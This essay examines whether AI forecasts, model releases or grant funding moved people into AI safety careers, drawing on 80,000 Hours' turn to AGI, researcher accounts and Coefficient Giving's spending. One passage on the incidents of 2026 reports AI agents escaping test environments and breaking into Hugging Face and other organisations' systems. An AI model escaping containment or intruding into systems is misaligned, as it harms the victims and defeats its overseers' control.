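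The indirect signs are weak. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, reports a fall in visits to the organization's website that year and attributes it mainly to reduced marketing. The video didn't bring in enough visitors to offset that reduction, but it could still have brought in many. If one view in a hundred had led to a visit, that would be 89,000 visits, or 1.3% of the 6.6 million in 2024, which is easy to miss. The update also reports that the job board was sending employers more low-quality candidates than in 2024. A wave of inexperienced people would have this effect, but so would a tighter job market or easier applications.

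The four-week gap between the video and GPT-5 is of limited use for isolating the video's effect, because most of the views came when GPT-5 was already in the news. Over three million of the 8.9 million views came in the first month, according to 80,000 Hours, so roughly two thirds came after GPT-5's release.

The team's second long video, released on 2 October 2025, allows a rough comparison between the audience for a forecast and the audience for a story about a released model's behaviour. It covered an incident that July, when xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". It had the same host, a similar budget of about $174,000 and an endorsement from the popular YouTuber Hank Green. By December it had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of watch time, both less than a third of the AI 2027 video's figures. Viewers watched 35% of it on average, compared with 29% of the AI 2027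 video.

The older video had a three-month head start, although views of both had slowed a lot by then, and its makers also attributed the gap to the novelty of a first video and a more emotional ending. Two videos are too few to settle the question, but the comparison favours the view that a story about the future with specific dates spreads further than a true story about a current model. The difference in viewing time suggests that the video that spreads further doesn't necessarily hold people's attention better.

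80,000 Hours chose AI 2027 for its first video because it thought a story would work on viewers who didn't yet know or trust the channel, while a video arguing that AI might threaten humanity's survival would need their trust first. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions takes more trust than an abstract argument with its assumptions laid out. Titotal's critique of the timelines model gives his view some support.

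AI Futures Project has a little evidence of its own about careers. It says it has run about 35 tabletop exercises, each lasting around four hours with 8 to 14 players, or about 280 to 490 places in total. Two players told the group that the exercise had caused them to shift their career path. That is about one place in 140 to 245, a far higher rate than one would expect from a video. But players heard about the exercises from earlier players, so they probably cared about AI already. The group doesn't say whether it asked the other players, or whether the two took safety jobs.

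The money most directly linked to AI 2027 went to its authors. By September 2025 they had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and $3.05 million from private donors. One small donor, the safety researcher Neel Nanda, wrote that the scenario's dates were substantially earlier than his own, but that he found it "scarily plausible" and it had made his thinking more concrete. The forecast prompted him to donate without persuading him of its date, which the calculation above can't explain.

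### The 80,000 Hours turn to AGI

80,000 Hours' own behaviour is better documented than that of its viewers. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already thought so. But until then it had also advised people on pandemics, nuclear weapons, global poverty and factory farming.

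In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, give three reasons for the shift. They thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people use that time.

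The first two reasons follow the same logic as the career calculation, and 80,000 Hours had been applying that logic for a while. It restarted its headhunting service in 2023, partly because its staff had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. It decided to start a video programme in mid-2024.

The turn came in the same spring as METR's paper and AI 2027, but the dates rule out the publication of AI 2027 as a cause and make METR's paper a very unlikely one. The announcement went up on the Effective Altruism Forum at 11:24 on 20 March, less than 19 hours after West posted METR's results there at 16:49 the day before. AI 2027 appeared two weeks after the turn. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), dated 4 April, described it as released that week.

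80,000 Hours had also been discussing the change for more than a year, according to Chana Messinger, who runs its video programme. Her account is second-hand, because she had recently joined and took no part in the decision, but it fits the other dates. Staff might have read a draft of AI 2027, since over 100 people commented on it before publication, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they did.

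Bowerman and 80,000 Hours did cite other forecasts: the combined prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website; a study of the limits on scaling AI by the research group Epoch; the views of people inside the leading AI companies; and a discussion of short timelines by Convergence Analysis, a think tank. Bowerman later explained that he had included Metaculus mainly to show how far expectations had moved. In March 2022 its forecasters expected AGI in about 2056 to 2058, according to another staff member, and by March 2025 they expected it in 2030. In the career calculation, that shift moves the median from about 35 years, where the doctorate wins easily, to five years, where the fellowship wins.

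A commenter, David Mathers, objected that the Metaculus question doesn't measure AGI in any sense that matters for the risks. An AI could satisfy it by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. None of this requires work that lasts for days or weeks, or learning a new job as quickly as a person would. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy. Internally, 80,000 Hours mostly uses Google DeepMind's definition, which requires an AI to match at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

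The objection undermines 2030 as a date for AGI but not the size of the change, because the forecasters were answering the same question in 2022 and 2025. Their answers moved by more than 25 years, most likely because of the models released in between, from ChatGPT to o1. So the turn is good evidence that forecasts can move an organisation, and that model releases had probably moved the forecasts first. It doesn't support the idea that METR's graph or AI 2027 did so.

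### What changed inside 80,000 Hours

The shift affected some parts of the organisation much more than others. Two weeks after the announcement, Bowerman posted tentative plans for each programme, and the review of 2023 to mid-2025 shows how some of them turned out.

| Programme | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 40% of main-feed content on AI over two years | About 80% planned |
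| Website | New articles on many problems | New articles only on subjects relevant to AGI; old ones stay up |
| Job board | Staff choose jobs across many causes | Higher bar for jobs outside AI; more automatic selection for global health, climate and animal welfare |
| Career advice | Most effort already on people interested in AI risk | Little change; higher bar for everyone else |
| Headhunting | Already focused on AI | Same focus; language models do more of the searching |
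| Video | New programme, first staff in early 2025 | First long video on AI 2027 |

The podcast and the website changed most. A host told a listener that only about 12 of the 38 podcast episodes in 2024 were about AI, which the team felt was too few for a subject it considered so urgent. The web team added an AI section, with an article on the case for AGI by 2030 and new pages on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse and the gradual loss of human influence. Advisers began approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of only waiting for applications.

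The organisation was already growing before the turn. Its headcount rose by 53% between 2022 and 2024, and reached 50 main staff around the end of 2025. It signed the contract with Penguin Random House for a new edition of its career guide in 2024, although the version published in May 2026 has two new chapters on AI. Its claim that energy and excitement had increased since the turn comes from a review that is, by its own account, more positive than a longer one would have been.

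80,000 Hours' recommendations matter because so many people start there. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. The forecasts could therefore affect even students who never read them, through 80,000 Hours, which had taken them seriously.

### Objections to the turn

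Much of the criticism was that the new focus would drive people away. An organiser of an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending new students to 80,000 Hours for career advice because the advice would now lean so heavily towards AI. A commenter who works on AI full time pointed to a survey in which about 30% of the movement's members said they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. He thought central organisations shouldn't commit entirely to one cause.

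Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, made the most persuasive version of this argument, because he accepts that AI matters most. He found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that does good, and he is quite sure he would have skipped a website about AI. What he read there eventually persuaded him that risks to human survival were a top priority, and the largest part of his donations the previous year went to AI. If many people take this route, a site that leads with AI could send fewer people into AI safety.

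Arden Koehler, who leads the 80,000 Hours website, acknowledged that the turn might well shrink the audience. She hoped it would also attract new people, such as older readers who respond to urgency, and she thought a smaller audience was an acceptable tradeoff because some careers do so much more good than others. There are still no figures to test these predictions. The site kept its general framing around careers that do good and continued to send new visitors to the career guide first, so it never made the change that Barbe feared.

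In *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, a newcomer to the movement called 80,000 Hours' pivot to AI potentially justified but was wary of the lack of transparency and consultation. Another critic wrote that the organisation was in effect declaring that the analysis of how to do the most good was finished. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at.

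A forum user called untanglerfish argued that if short timelines had prompted 80,000 Hours' change of strategy, the organisation should commit in advance to reversing it if those timelines proved wrong. The trigger could be, for example, AI investment falling below a set amount or models failing to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, though it named none in the announcement.

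80,000 Hours then moved its dates later. Until January 2026 its strategy page referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to AGI "within the next decade", and in a footnote 80,000 Hours says it considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than the period before 2030, with neither getting more than half of the probability, which puts its median after 2030. The strategy stayed the same. This is reasonable if AGI within ten years is close enough to justify it, but it also means that the strategy never depended on the exact date.

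### Whether near dates drive people away

A near date can also give people a reason not to move into safety work. In the career calculation, the fellowship is worth 20.7 when the median is 15 years away and only 4.9 when it is four years away. Someone who decides by the total useful work ahead of them will find the move less attractive as the date approaches, whichever route they choose.

The usual answer is that a year of safety work becomes more valuable as AGI gets closer, because little time is left and few people are doing the work. If the median timeline falls from 15 years to four, each year would have to become about 4.3 times more valuable to make up for the lost years. 80,000 Hours believes something like this when it describes a window of opportunity that will close. This is plausible, but it is a separate claim from the forecast, since a person can accept that AGI is four years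 away and conclude that four years isn't long enough to matter.

Some people did react with despair. Under the launch post for the AI 2027 video, one commenter described dread and a sense that nothing could be done, and thought it would be worse for young viewers, many of whom wouldn't finish university until after 2027. Another had been avoiding everything about the scenario to protect her mental health, though she said the video's manner helped her get through it. These comments don't show how common the reaction is, because people who give up are unlikely to write about it. The video's 97.3% approval rate on YouTube doesn't help much, since a viewer can like a video and still feel hopeless.

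Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has tried to answer this worry with practical advice. In a May 2026 interview he described three possible futures, ranging from AGI by 2029 to decades without much progress, and argued that not everyone should bet on the earliest date. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official, so the graduate has more reason to prepare for a later date. He also said that people could move into many policy, communications and operations jobs within a couple of months. In the career calculation, a near date takes almost no value from a plan with such a short training period. With a median of four years, a year of training reduces the plan's value by 16%, and three months reduces it by 4%.

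Short timelines can also keep people in their current fields. One critic of the turn argued that if transformative AI is five years away, people who have spent their careers on nuclear risks should be doing their most effective work right now, in their own field. The calculation supports her, because an expert who stays needs no retraining, and that advantage grows as the date gets nearer. Short timelines therefore favour moves by people whose skills transfer immediately and discourage moves by those who would have to start again, so a persuasive forecast could make some of the most experienced people less likely to switch.

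Others thought the forecasts called for a different kind of action. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that he saw no credible way for the arrival of AGI to go well, and that the organisation should campaign to shut down AGI development instead of steering talented people into companies racing to build it. 80,000 Hours includes work on how to slow or pause AI in its new focus, although Koehler doubted that the whole world could be persuaded to stop. Someone who joined a protest group because of AI 2027 wouldn't appear in any count of safety researchers.

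Short-timeline forecasts may also move people into the AI companies themselves. An academic who had worked with OpenAI's policy staff clicked through from the AI 2027 video to the 80,000 Hours job board in the week of the video's release and found that three of the top five jobs were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He estimated that tens of thousands of viewers would click through as he had if 1% of them considered changing careers, and he worried that young and inexperienced people would end up helping those companies build AGI faster. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they don't list jobs developing more capable AI at the leading companies and post only jobs they think can contribute to safety. People in the field disagree about whether safety jobs at these companies reduce the risks, so even an exact count of the viewers who took one wouldn't show how much good the video did.

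## The case that model releases moved people

Someone who saw a chatbot fail at a task one year and finish it the next has learned something about the pace of progress without having to trust a forecast. If most people came to worry about AI this way, the forecasts of 2025 only summarised what their readers had already seen.

The history of Kokotajlo's forecasts supports this view. In 2026 he moved his dates earlier, partly because one new model had impressed him. He had also posted a year-by-year scenario in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and few people outside a small online community read it. AI 2027 had more authors and better production, so the comparison is imperfect, but its readers had also spent more than two years using the kind of system it described.

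AI researchers in general shortened their timelines after major model releases. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked them when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation. Combined, the 774 answers implied a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2164 in the previous year's survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, but no forecast with an audience like AI 2027's did. This shift didn't have to change anyone's career, though, because the new date was still 93 years away.

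### ChatGPT and the worry of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is the clearest case of someone these releases moved, because he had already encountered the arguments and they hadn't moved him. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of AI, before its publication in 2019. In his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood the danger intellectually but still believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He felt good about his research and continued it.

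When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then made visible progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to AI systems. He had thought existing designs lacked something needed for it, but now it seemed likely that OpenAI had only used more computing power and more or better training. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and only then began to question whether his work matched his values.

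So a date did matter to Bengio, but he worked it out himself from the models, and he behaved differently afterwards. He signed the spring 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes him as saying that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. That June, he told a debate audience in Toronto that he would reorient his research towards safe applications, as Snyder (2023) reported in *Yoshua Bengio to focus on safe applications for AI*. Later that year, TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio* said he meant to start shifting towards technical safety research.

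In 2025 he launched LawZero, a safety non-profit, which McAleese lists with ten staff. Those ten count as growth in the year of the forecasts, although he changed his mind in the winter of 2022–23. A release can therefore take more than two years to show up in a count of the field, and a rise in 2025 may be a late result of ChatGPT.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also changed his mind because of a model, though one that the public couldn't yet use. He told Ben Lazarus of the *Spectator* that he was shocked that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he also relied on the argument that many copies of a digital model can share whatever one of them learns, which human brains can't do. He left Google in May 2023, at 75, partly because of his age.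 He then warned people in public, which brought AI safety a great deal of attention, but he didn't take a job in the field.

Both men are weak evidence about the typical case. Journalists interviewed them because they were famous, and a mid-career engineer whom ChatGPT had moved in the same way would have left no such record. The largest number from that spring is the pause letter's 27,000 signatures by early May, according to Brown, but signing takes only a minute, so the count is weak evidence that people moved into AI safety.

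ChatGPT also reassured some people. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, one member wrote that the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not that surprising to anyone who had followed progress closely. The member now thought long timelines less likely, but had become much more optimistic about training AI to behave reasonably in normal situations, because OpenAI had just done it. They still considered alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, the most important issue. But a newcomer who drew the optimistic lesson from ChatGPT would have had less reason to join the field.

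### What the 2023 wave left behind

McAleese's spreadsheets are unreliable on hiring, but they give the year each organisation began. Counting the entries in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by founding year gives a rough test of whether new institutions followed ChatGPT. The count excludes 2025, which was incomplete, and a few organisations appear on both of his lists.

| Founded in | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
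|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

The technical side grew fastest before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. People who did safety research were already following progress, so they learned less from ChatGPT than everyone else did. The non-technical side grew afterwards. McAleese's new non-technical entries for 2023 include the UK's AI Security Institute and the campaign groups Pause AI and ControlAI, as one would expect if ChatGPT had brought AI safety to the attention of governments and the public. The numbers are small, and McAleese may have missed older groups that closed or changed their names.

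One of the eleven non-technical organisations founded in 2024 is AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027.

The jump in safety's share of conference papers between 2023 and 2024 also came at roughly the time we would expect papers from people who started working on safety after ChatGPT's release.

Requests for career advice fit this case less well. Applications to 80,000 Hours' advising service rose 158% in 2022 and 40% in 2023, so the steepest rise was almost over when ChatGPT appeared. The organisation's spending nearly doubled in 2022, from $3.4 million to $6.7 million, which explains the jump at least as well as any model release does. The applications also covered every cause 80,000 Hours advised on, not just AI.

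The precedent is therefore good evidence that model releases can move people into AI safety without a famous forecast. The evidence is stronger for policy and campaigning than for research, and nobody has counted how many people moved.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. 80,000 Hours comes closest to being an organisation that changed course because of them. It announced its turn to AGI exactly three months after OpenAI announced o3, but its staff had been discussing the change for more than a year, so the discussion began at least six months before o1-preview. Reasoning models therefore can't have prompted the discussion, though they may have helped to settle it.

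People who name o1 or DeepSeek's R1 as their reason for moving into safety work are hard to find. These models improved most in mathematics, science and programming, which most chatbot users never test, so users could easily have missed the improvement. Forecasters, including METR's researchers and the AI 2027 group, took the faster progress of 2024 seriously, and ordinary readers may have first heard about it from them. If so, the reasoning models are weak evidence that releases moved people directly.

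### The coding agents of late 2025

Programmers saw the next advance for themselves. *November Inflection*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes how Claude Opus 4.5, used with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed the way many of them worked. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed an "invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve much harder coding problems. Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades, wrote his last line of code by hand around that time and has since directed AI agents instead. The Christmas break also gave people who had been too busy to try the agents a couple of free weeks to do so.

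This is about as direct as experience of progress gets, and it needed no forecast. But Willison and Tornhill describe a new way of making software, and a programmer who has just become much more productive has a good reason to stay in the job, at least while it exists. The agents certainly changed the minds of some people already working on AI risk, including Kokotajlo, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they led programmers to take up safety work.

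### Mythos Preview and the results in mathematics

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, doesn't fit the argument from personal experience well, because Anthropic didn't put it on general sale. Most people learned of its abilities by reading somebody else's account, as they would with a forecast. The model mattered a lot to people who follow METR's graph, but no organisation seems to have named it as the reason for expanding its safety work.

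Another AI advance did coincide with a recruitment drive. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* announced that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, was founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and grow to between 30 and 100 by September 2027. At 100 people, it would add about a sixth to the technical workforce in McAleese's count.

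The blogger recommended the institute to mathematicians who were "depressed about Navier-Stokes" and wondering what was left for them to do. This is a guess about the applicants' motives, but a plausible one. No forecast of 2025 could have supplied that motive, because it comes from watching a machine do one's own work. The announcement doesn't give Tsimerman's reasons for founding the institute, and the hiring figures are targets.

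80,000 Hours' most urgent appeal so far also cites the results in mathematics. In *It’s still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode published as an article on 30 November 2026, Rodriguez tells listeners that she used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when people asked whether to switch to AI safety, and that she will no longer hedge. Among her reasons is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, and he has since suggested that what AI did to mathematics could be about to happen to AI research. Rodriguez's appeal depends on a date, because she thinks a point of no return may be only 12 to 18 months away. That date moved because of what the models had done, which fits the case that releases drive forecasts, but her listeners will mostly notice the date itself.

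### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its own agents, during tests, had got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. Unlike forecasts and model releases, these incidents had victims. Also in July, staff at AI companies expressed their own worries in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

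Some of that summer's concern arose independently of the incidents. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, an NPR report (Huo, 2026), includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Public interest surged in the second week of September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He wrote in a post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 159 million views by 10 September, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

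Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that years of warnings about AI risk had little lasting effect on the public before 2026. The Hugging Face incident and the Navier–Stokes result then made people receptive, and Coxon's resignation, which looked fairly ordinary, set off the reaction. Earlier resignations give this some support, because they drew far less notice. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* points out that William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI over safety, and that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that the world was in peril.

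The comparison isn't conclusive, because Coxon's post was blunter than theirs and included a deadline. The post, which was the most widely read statement about AI risk that autumn, was therefore a kind of short-timeline forecast, made by an insider without a model or a graph.

Signs of any effect on recruitment are few:

- Some people stopped building AI. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, he told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Robert O'Callahan resigned from a Google DeepMind team that was designing faster AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, as Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Giving up pay is much stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, but leaving an AI company is not the same as joining the safety field.
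- OpenAI advertised jobs after the Hugging Face incident, but the ones in Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* were for people to explain its safety work to the public.
- Staff began to organise. Pamela Mishkin set up a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold the companies' chief executives to their promises to slow down, and its members can take part without changing jobs.
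- OpenAI fired three safety employees in October, according to Zvi's *AI #189*, so not all the movement was inwards.

80,000 Hours has tried to use the attention to persuade people to change careers. Its page *What should you do next?* gives each kind of reader a short "why now". It tells staff at AI companies that their influence may soon disappear, and people in public life that AI is rising in importance to the public faster than any other issue. Neither passage mentions a new model. The attention has itself become a reason to move into AI safety, which makes it harder still to say what first caused people to move.

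Hiring takes months, so it is too early for the summer's incidents to show up in staff numbers. The public's interest may not last. The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one September week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

### A release for every rise

The most serious problem with this view is that companies release models so often that almost any rise in interest follows one. The 740 days from o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 show how often this happens, even counting only the 12 best-known releases and announcements. A day picked at random from that period has a 41% chance of falling within 30 days after one of them, and a 69% chance of falling within 60 days. So if a programme's applications jumped for an unrelated reason, the jump could usually be attributed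 to a recent release.

The full calendar is much more crowded than that. Zvi's *AI #190* covers a week in October 2026 in which Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder. About a month later, his *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and two new Google models called Hydrogen and Neon. If every model is counted, a rise is almost certain to coincide with some release, so the match is almost no evidence that the release caused it.

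Bengio's account doesn't depend on timing, so this objection doesn't undermine it. He names the models, says which ability surprised him, and describes what he believed before and after. The objection is also fairly weak against the 2023 wave as a whole, since ChatGPT was an unusually large event and the public had seen nothing like it before. There is little evidence of this kind for the rises of 2025 and 2026, so crediting them to o3 or Claude Opus 4.5 on timing alone is guesswork.

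Hardly any of the hundreds of millions of people who use these models changed career, which is the other common objection. But a tiny response rate can't show whether releases or forecasts moved people. If ChatGPT had 300 million users and had recruited all 1,100 people in McAleese's count by itself, that would still be fewer than four in every million. The rate would also be tiny for the AI 2027 video.

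The few people who respond to a release are likely to be those whose expectations it contradicted. Bengio had firm views about what the existing designs couldn't do, and Hinton had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain. A user who never thought that explaining a joke was hard for a computer has nothing to revise when a computer explains one. Releases therefore probably move experts and heavy users more than the general public, and experts who had thought human-level AI was far away more than people who already followed the field closely.

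## The case that money and places set the pace

An engineer alarmed by a new model still needs someone to pay for a move into safety work. Non-profit safety organisations depend largely on grants, and training programmes can admit only as many people as their budgets and mentors allow. The number of people entering the field may therefore follow funders' decisions, regardless of which forecasts newcomers have read or which models they have used.

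Take any one kind of job. Let $P$ be the number of funded places and $Q$ the number of suitable people who would accept one. The number who start work is then

$$H = \min(P, Q)$$

If there are ten suitable candidates for every place, a forecast that doubles the number of candidates leaves $H$ unchanged, and only more places can raise it. If places are unfilled for lack of candidates, more money doesn't raise $H$, and persuading people matters a great deal. AI safety seems to have had more suitable beginners than places for them, but too few experienced candidates to fill the places it had.

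### Places for beginners

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave $250,000 to a summer programme that a few students were running as a side project. It became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which gives aspiring researchers a mentor and a project. Its first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, with 4–7% of applicants admitted, which implies 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort. If AI 2027 had doubled the number of applicants, MATS would still have trained about 100 people at a time, though it could have picked stronger ones.

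MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full time in AI safety. Because it rejects at least 93% of applicants, many of the people it admits would probably have found such jobs anyway, so the 80% figure probably overstates the effect of getting a place.

Some of these places were clearly not a result of the 2025 forecasts. Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 for the winter 2024–25 cohort's research projects, which began before either forecast came out.

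GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, is smaller. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a record 74 people took its full-time, three-month fellowship in 2025, the first year it ran cohorts in both Washington and London. Its research team grew from 11 to 17. Adding a second city creates places whether or not more people apply, although GovAI probably expected to fill them. Ben Garfinkel, its director, introduces the year's work by describing how products such as Claude Code had already changed software development.

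### When Open Philanthropy decided to spend more

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (finding and training people), with over $1 billion expected in 2026.

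The 2025 increase began before the forecasts. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. On 6 March 2025, 13 days before METR published its paper, Open Philanthropy's chief executive called that rate "too slow" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). He blamed difficulty in hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants, and thought his organisation had been slow to see how AI progress was making technical work more worthwhile. By then, it had invited researchers to apply for at least $40 million.

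Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited applications because AI models were steadily improving and because many researchers and developers now expected human-level AI within a decade. The second reason is a kind of forecast, but it was a general opinion among researchers rather than anything published that spring. The UK government was also paying for outside research, and Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to three schemes at the UK's AI Security Institute, including grants for systemic safety and bounties for new tests of AI models.

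Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. This rise made up about 60% of the increase in its AI commitments that year, and the added money went through the programme that had opened its call for proposals before the forecasts appeared.

The forecasts may still have affected the size of the increase. Open Philanthropy had said it would spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough. The first stage of an application required only 300 words, and the deadline of 15 April fell 12 days after AI 2027 appeared, so a worried reader had time to apply. Nobody has published how many did. Coefficient Giving attributes the growth to its judgement in early 2025 that better models had made safety experiments easier, so the field was now limited more by money and people than by ideas.

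Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within roughly two months, so a researcher who applied on the last day would have heard in June and might have started in the autumn. A count of new starters in late 2025 would show a rise after AI 2027 was published, although the invitation that led to many of those jobs came earlier.

That March, Berger wrote that timelines had "seemingly shortened" and that Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. The forecasts came out while Open Philanthropy was still deciding, so if they influenced any large budget, it was most likely this one.

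A year later, Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted much better than he had, especially in the last couple of months. He had begun each of the past few years half expecting progress to slow down. His reasons for changing his mind included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and METR's time horizons, whose graph Coefficient Giving reprinted in the letter. So METR's trend had reached the person in charge, but he cited it alongside the models it measures, and he didn't name AI 2027 in that passage.

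Berger also warned in the March 2026 letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because starting new organisations takes a lot of staff time. By May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post advertising jobs at Coefficient Giving, put the expected total at about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone. The post opens with Claude Mythos Preview, announced the month before, and adds that many employees of AI companies expect AI to do all AI research within a year or two. No other organisation seems to have come as close to naming Mythos Preview as a reason for expanding safety work, though job advertisements have an incentive to open with something dramatic.

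In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI grantmaking attributed the urgency to shorter timelines and a wave of new donors. The grantmaking head's own timelines had shortened mainly because of rapid progress in capabilities, coding agents, daily use of AI and AI companies' revenue. Coefficient Giving wants the field to be ready for the new donors, and organisations need time to hire and grow.

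August was also the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the attack may have influenced some of Coefficient Giving's decisions. The grantmaker mentions the attack only to describe how a researcher at Redwood Research, one of the grantees, helped to investigate it, and it had already sped up its approvals that spring. But it can react to events within weeks. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians 12 days after first talking to him.

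### Money that AI 2027 did bring in

The clearest case of a forecast leading to a grant is small. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote drafts of AI 2027, runs a grants round that funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists $30,000 for Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, writes AI scenarios for European policymakers. Alexander explains the grant by saying that he and his colleagues were "encouraged by the reception of the AI 2027 scenario" in the United States.

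So his stated reason is that the scenario got attention, not that AGI is near. He had also helped write the scenario whose success he was judging. The grant was under 2% of the roughly $1.6 million in the published list. In the same round, Good Ancestors Australia, an AI policy group that grew out of a grant Alexander made in 2021, received more than twice as much.

Nearly all of the $30,000 paid 85% of one analyst's salary from January to April 2026, or about three and a half months of work, according to the think tank's final report, posted on the funding site Manifund under *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*. The team already had five scenarios, ranging from slow progress to an intelligence explosion, and used them to test more than 40 policy options. It published the 20 that held up in all five. Money raised by a story with a single near date therefore paid for work designed to hold up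 whether AGI comes soon or late. The report mentions no new recruits.

AI 2027 raised far more for its own authors. AI Futures Project asked for $1.9–4.7 million to keep going through 2026 and make up to five job offers. By September 2025 it had received $4.49 million, near the top of that range, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the next $500,000. The group didn't give the fund's reasons when it announced the fund's grant, but the scenario's success very likely played some part. Austin Chen, who approved the project on Manifund and gave a small sum himself, wrote that it had shaped how he thought about the next few years of AI.

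All this money, including the $30,000, comes to 1.3% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2025. It paid for writing and explaining scenarios, and could have created about five new jobs.

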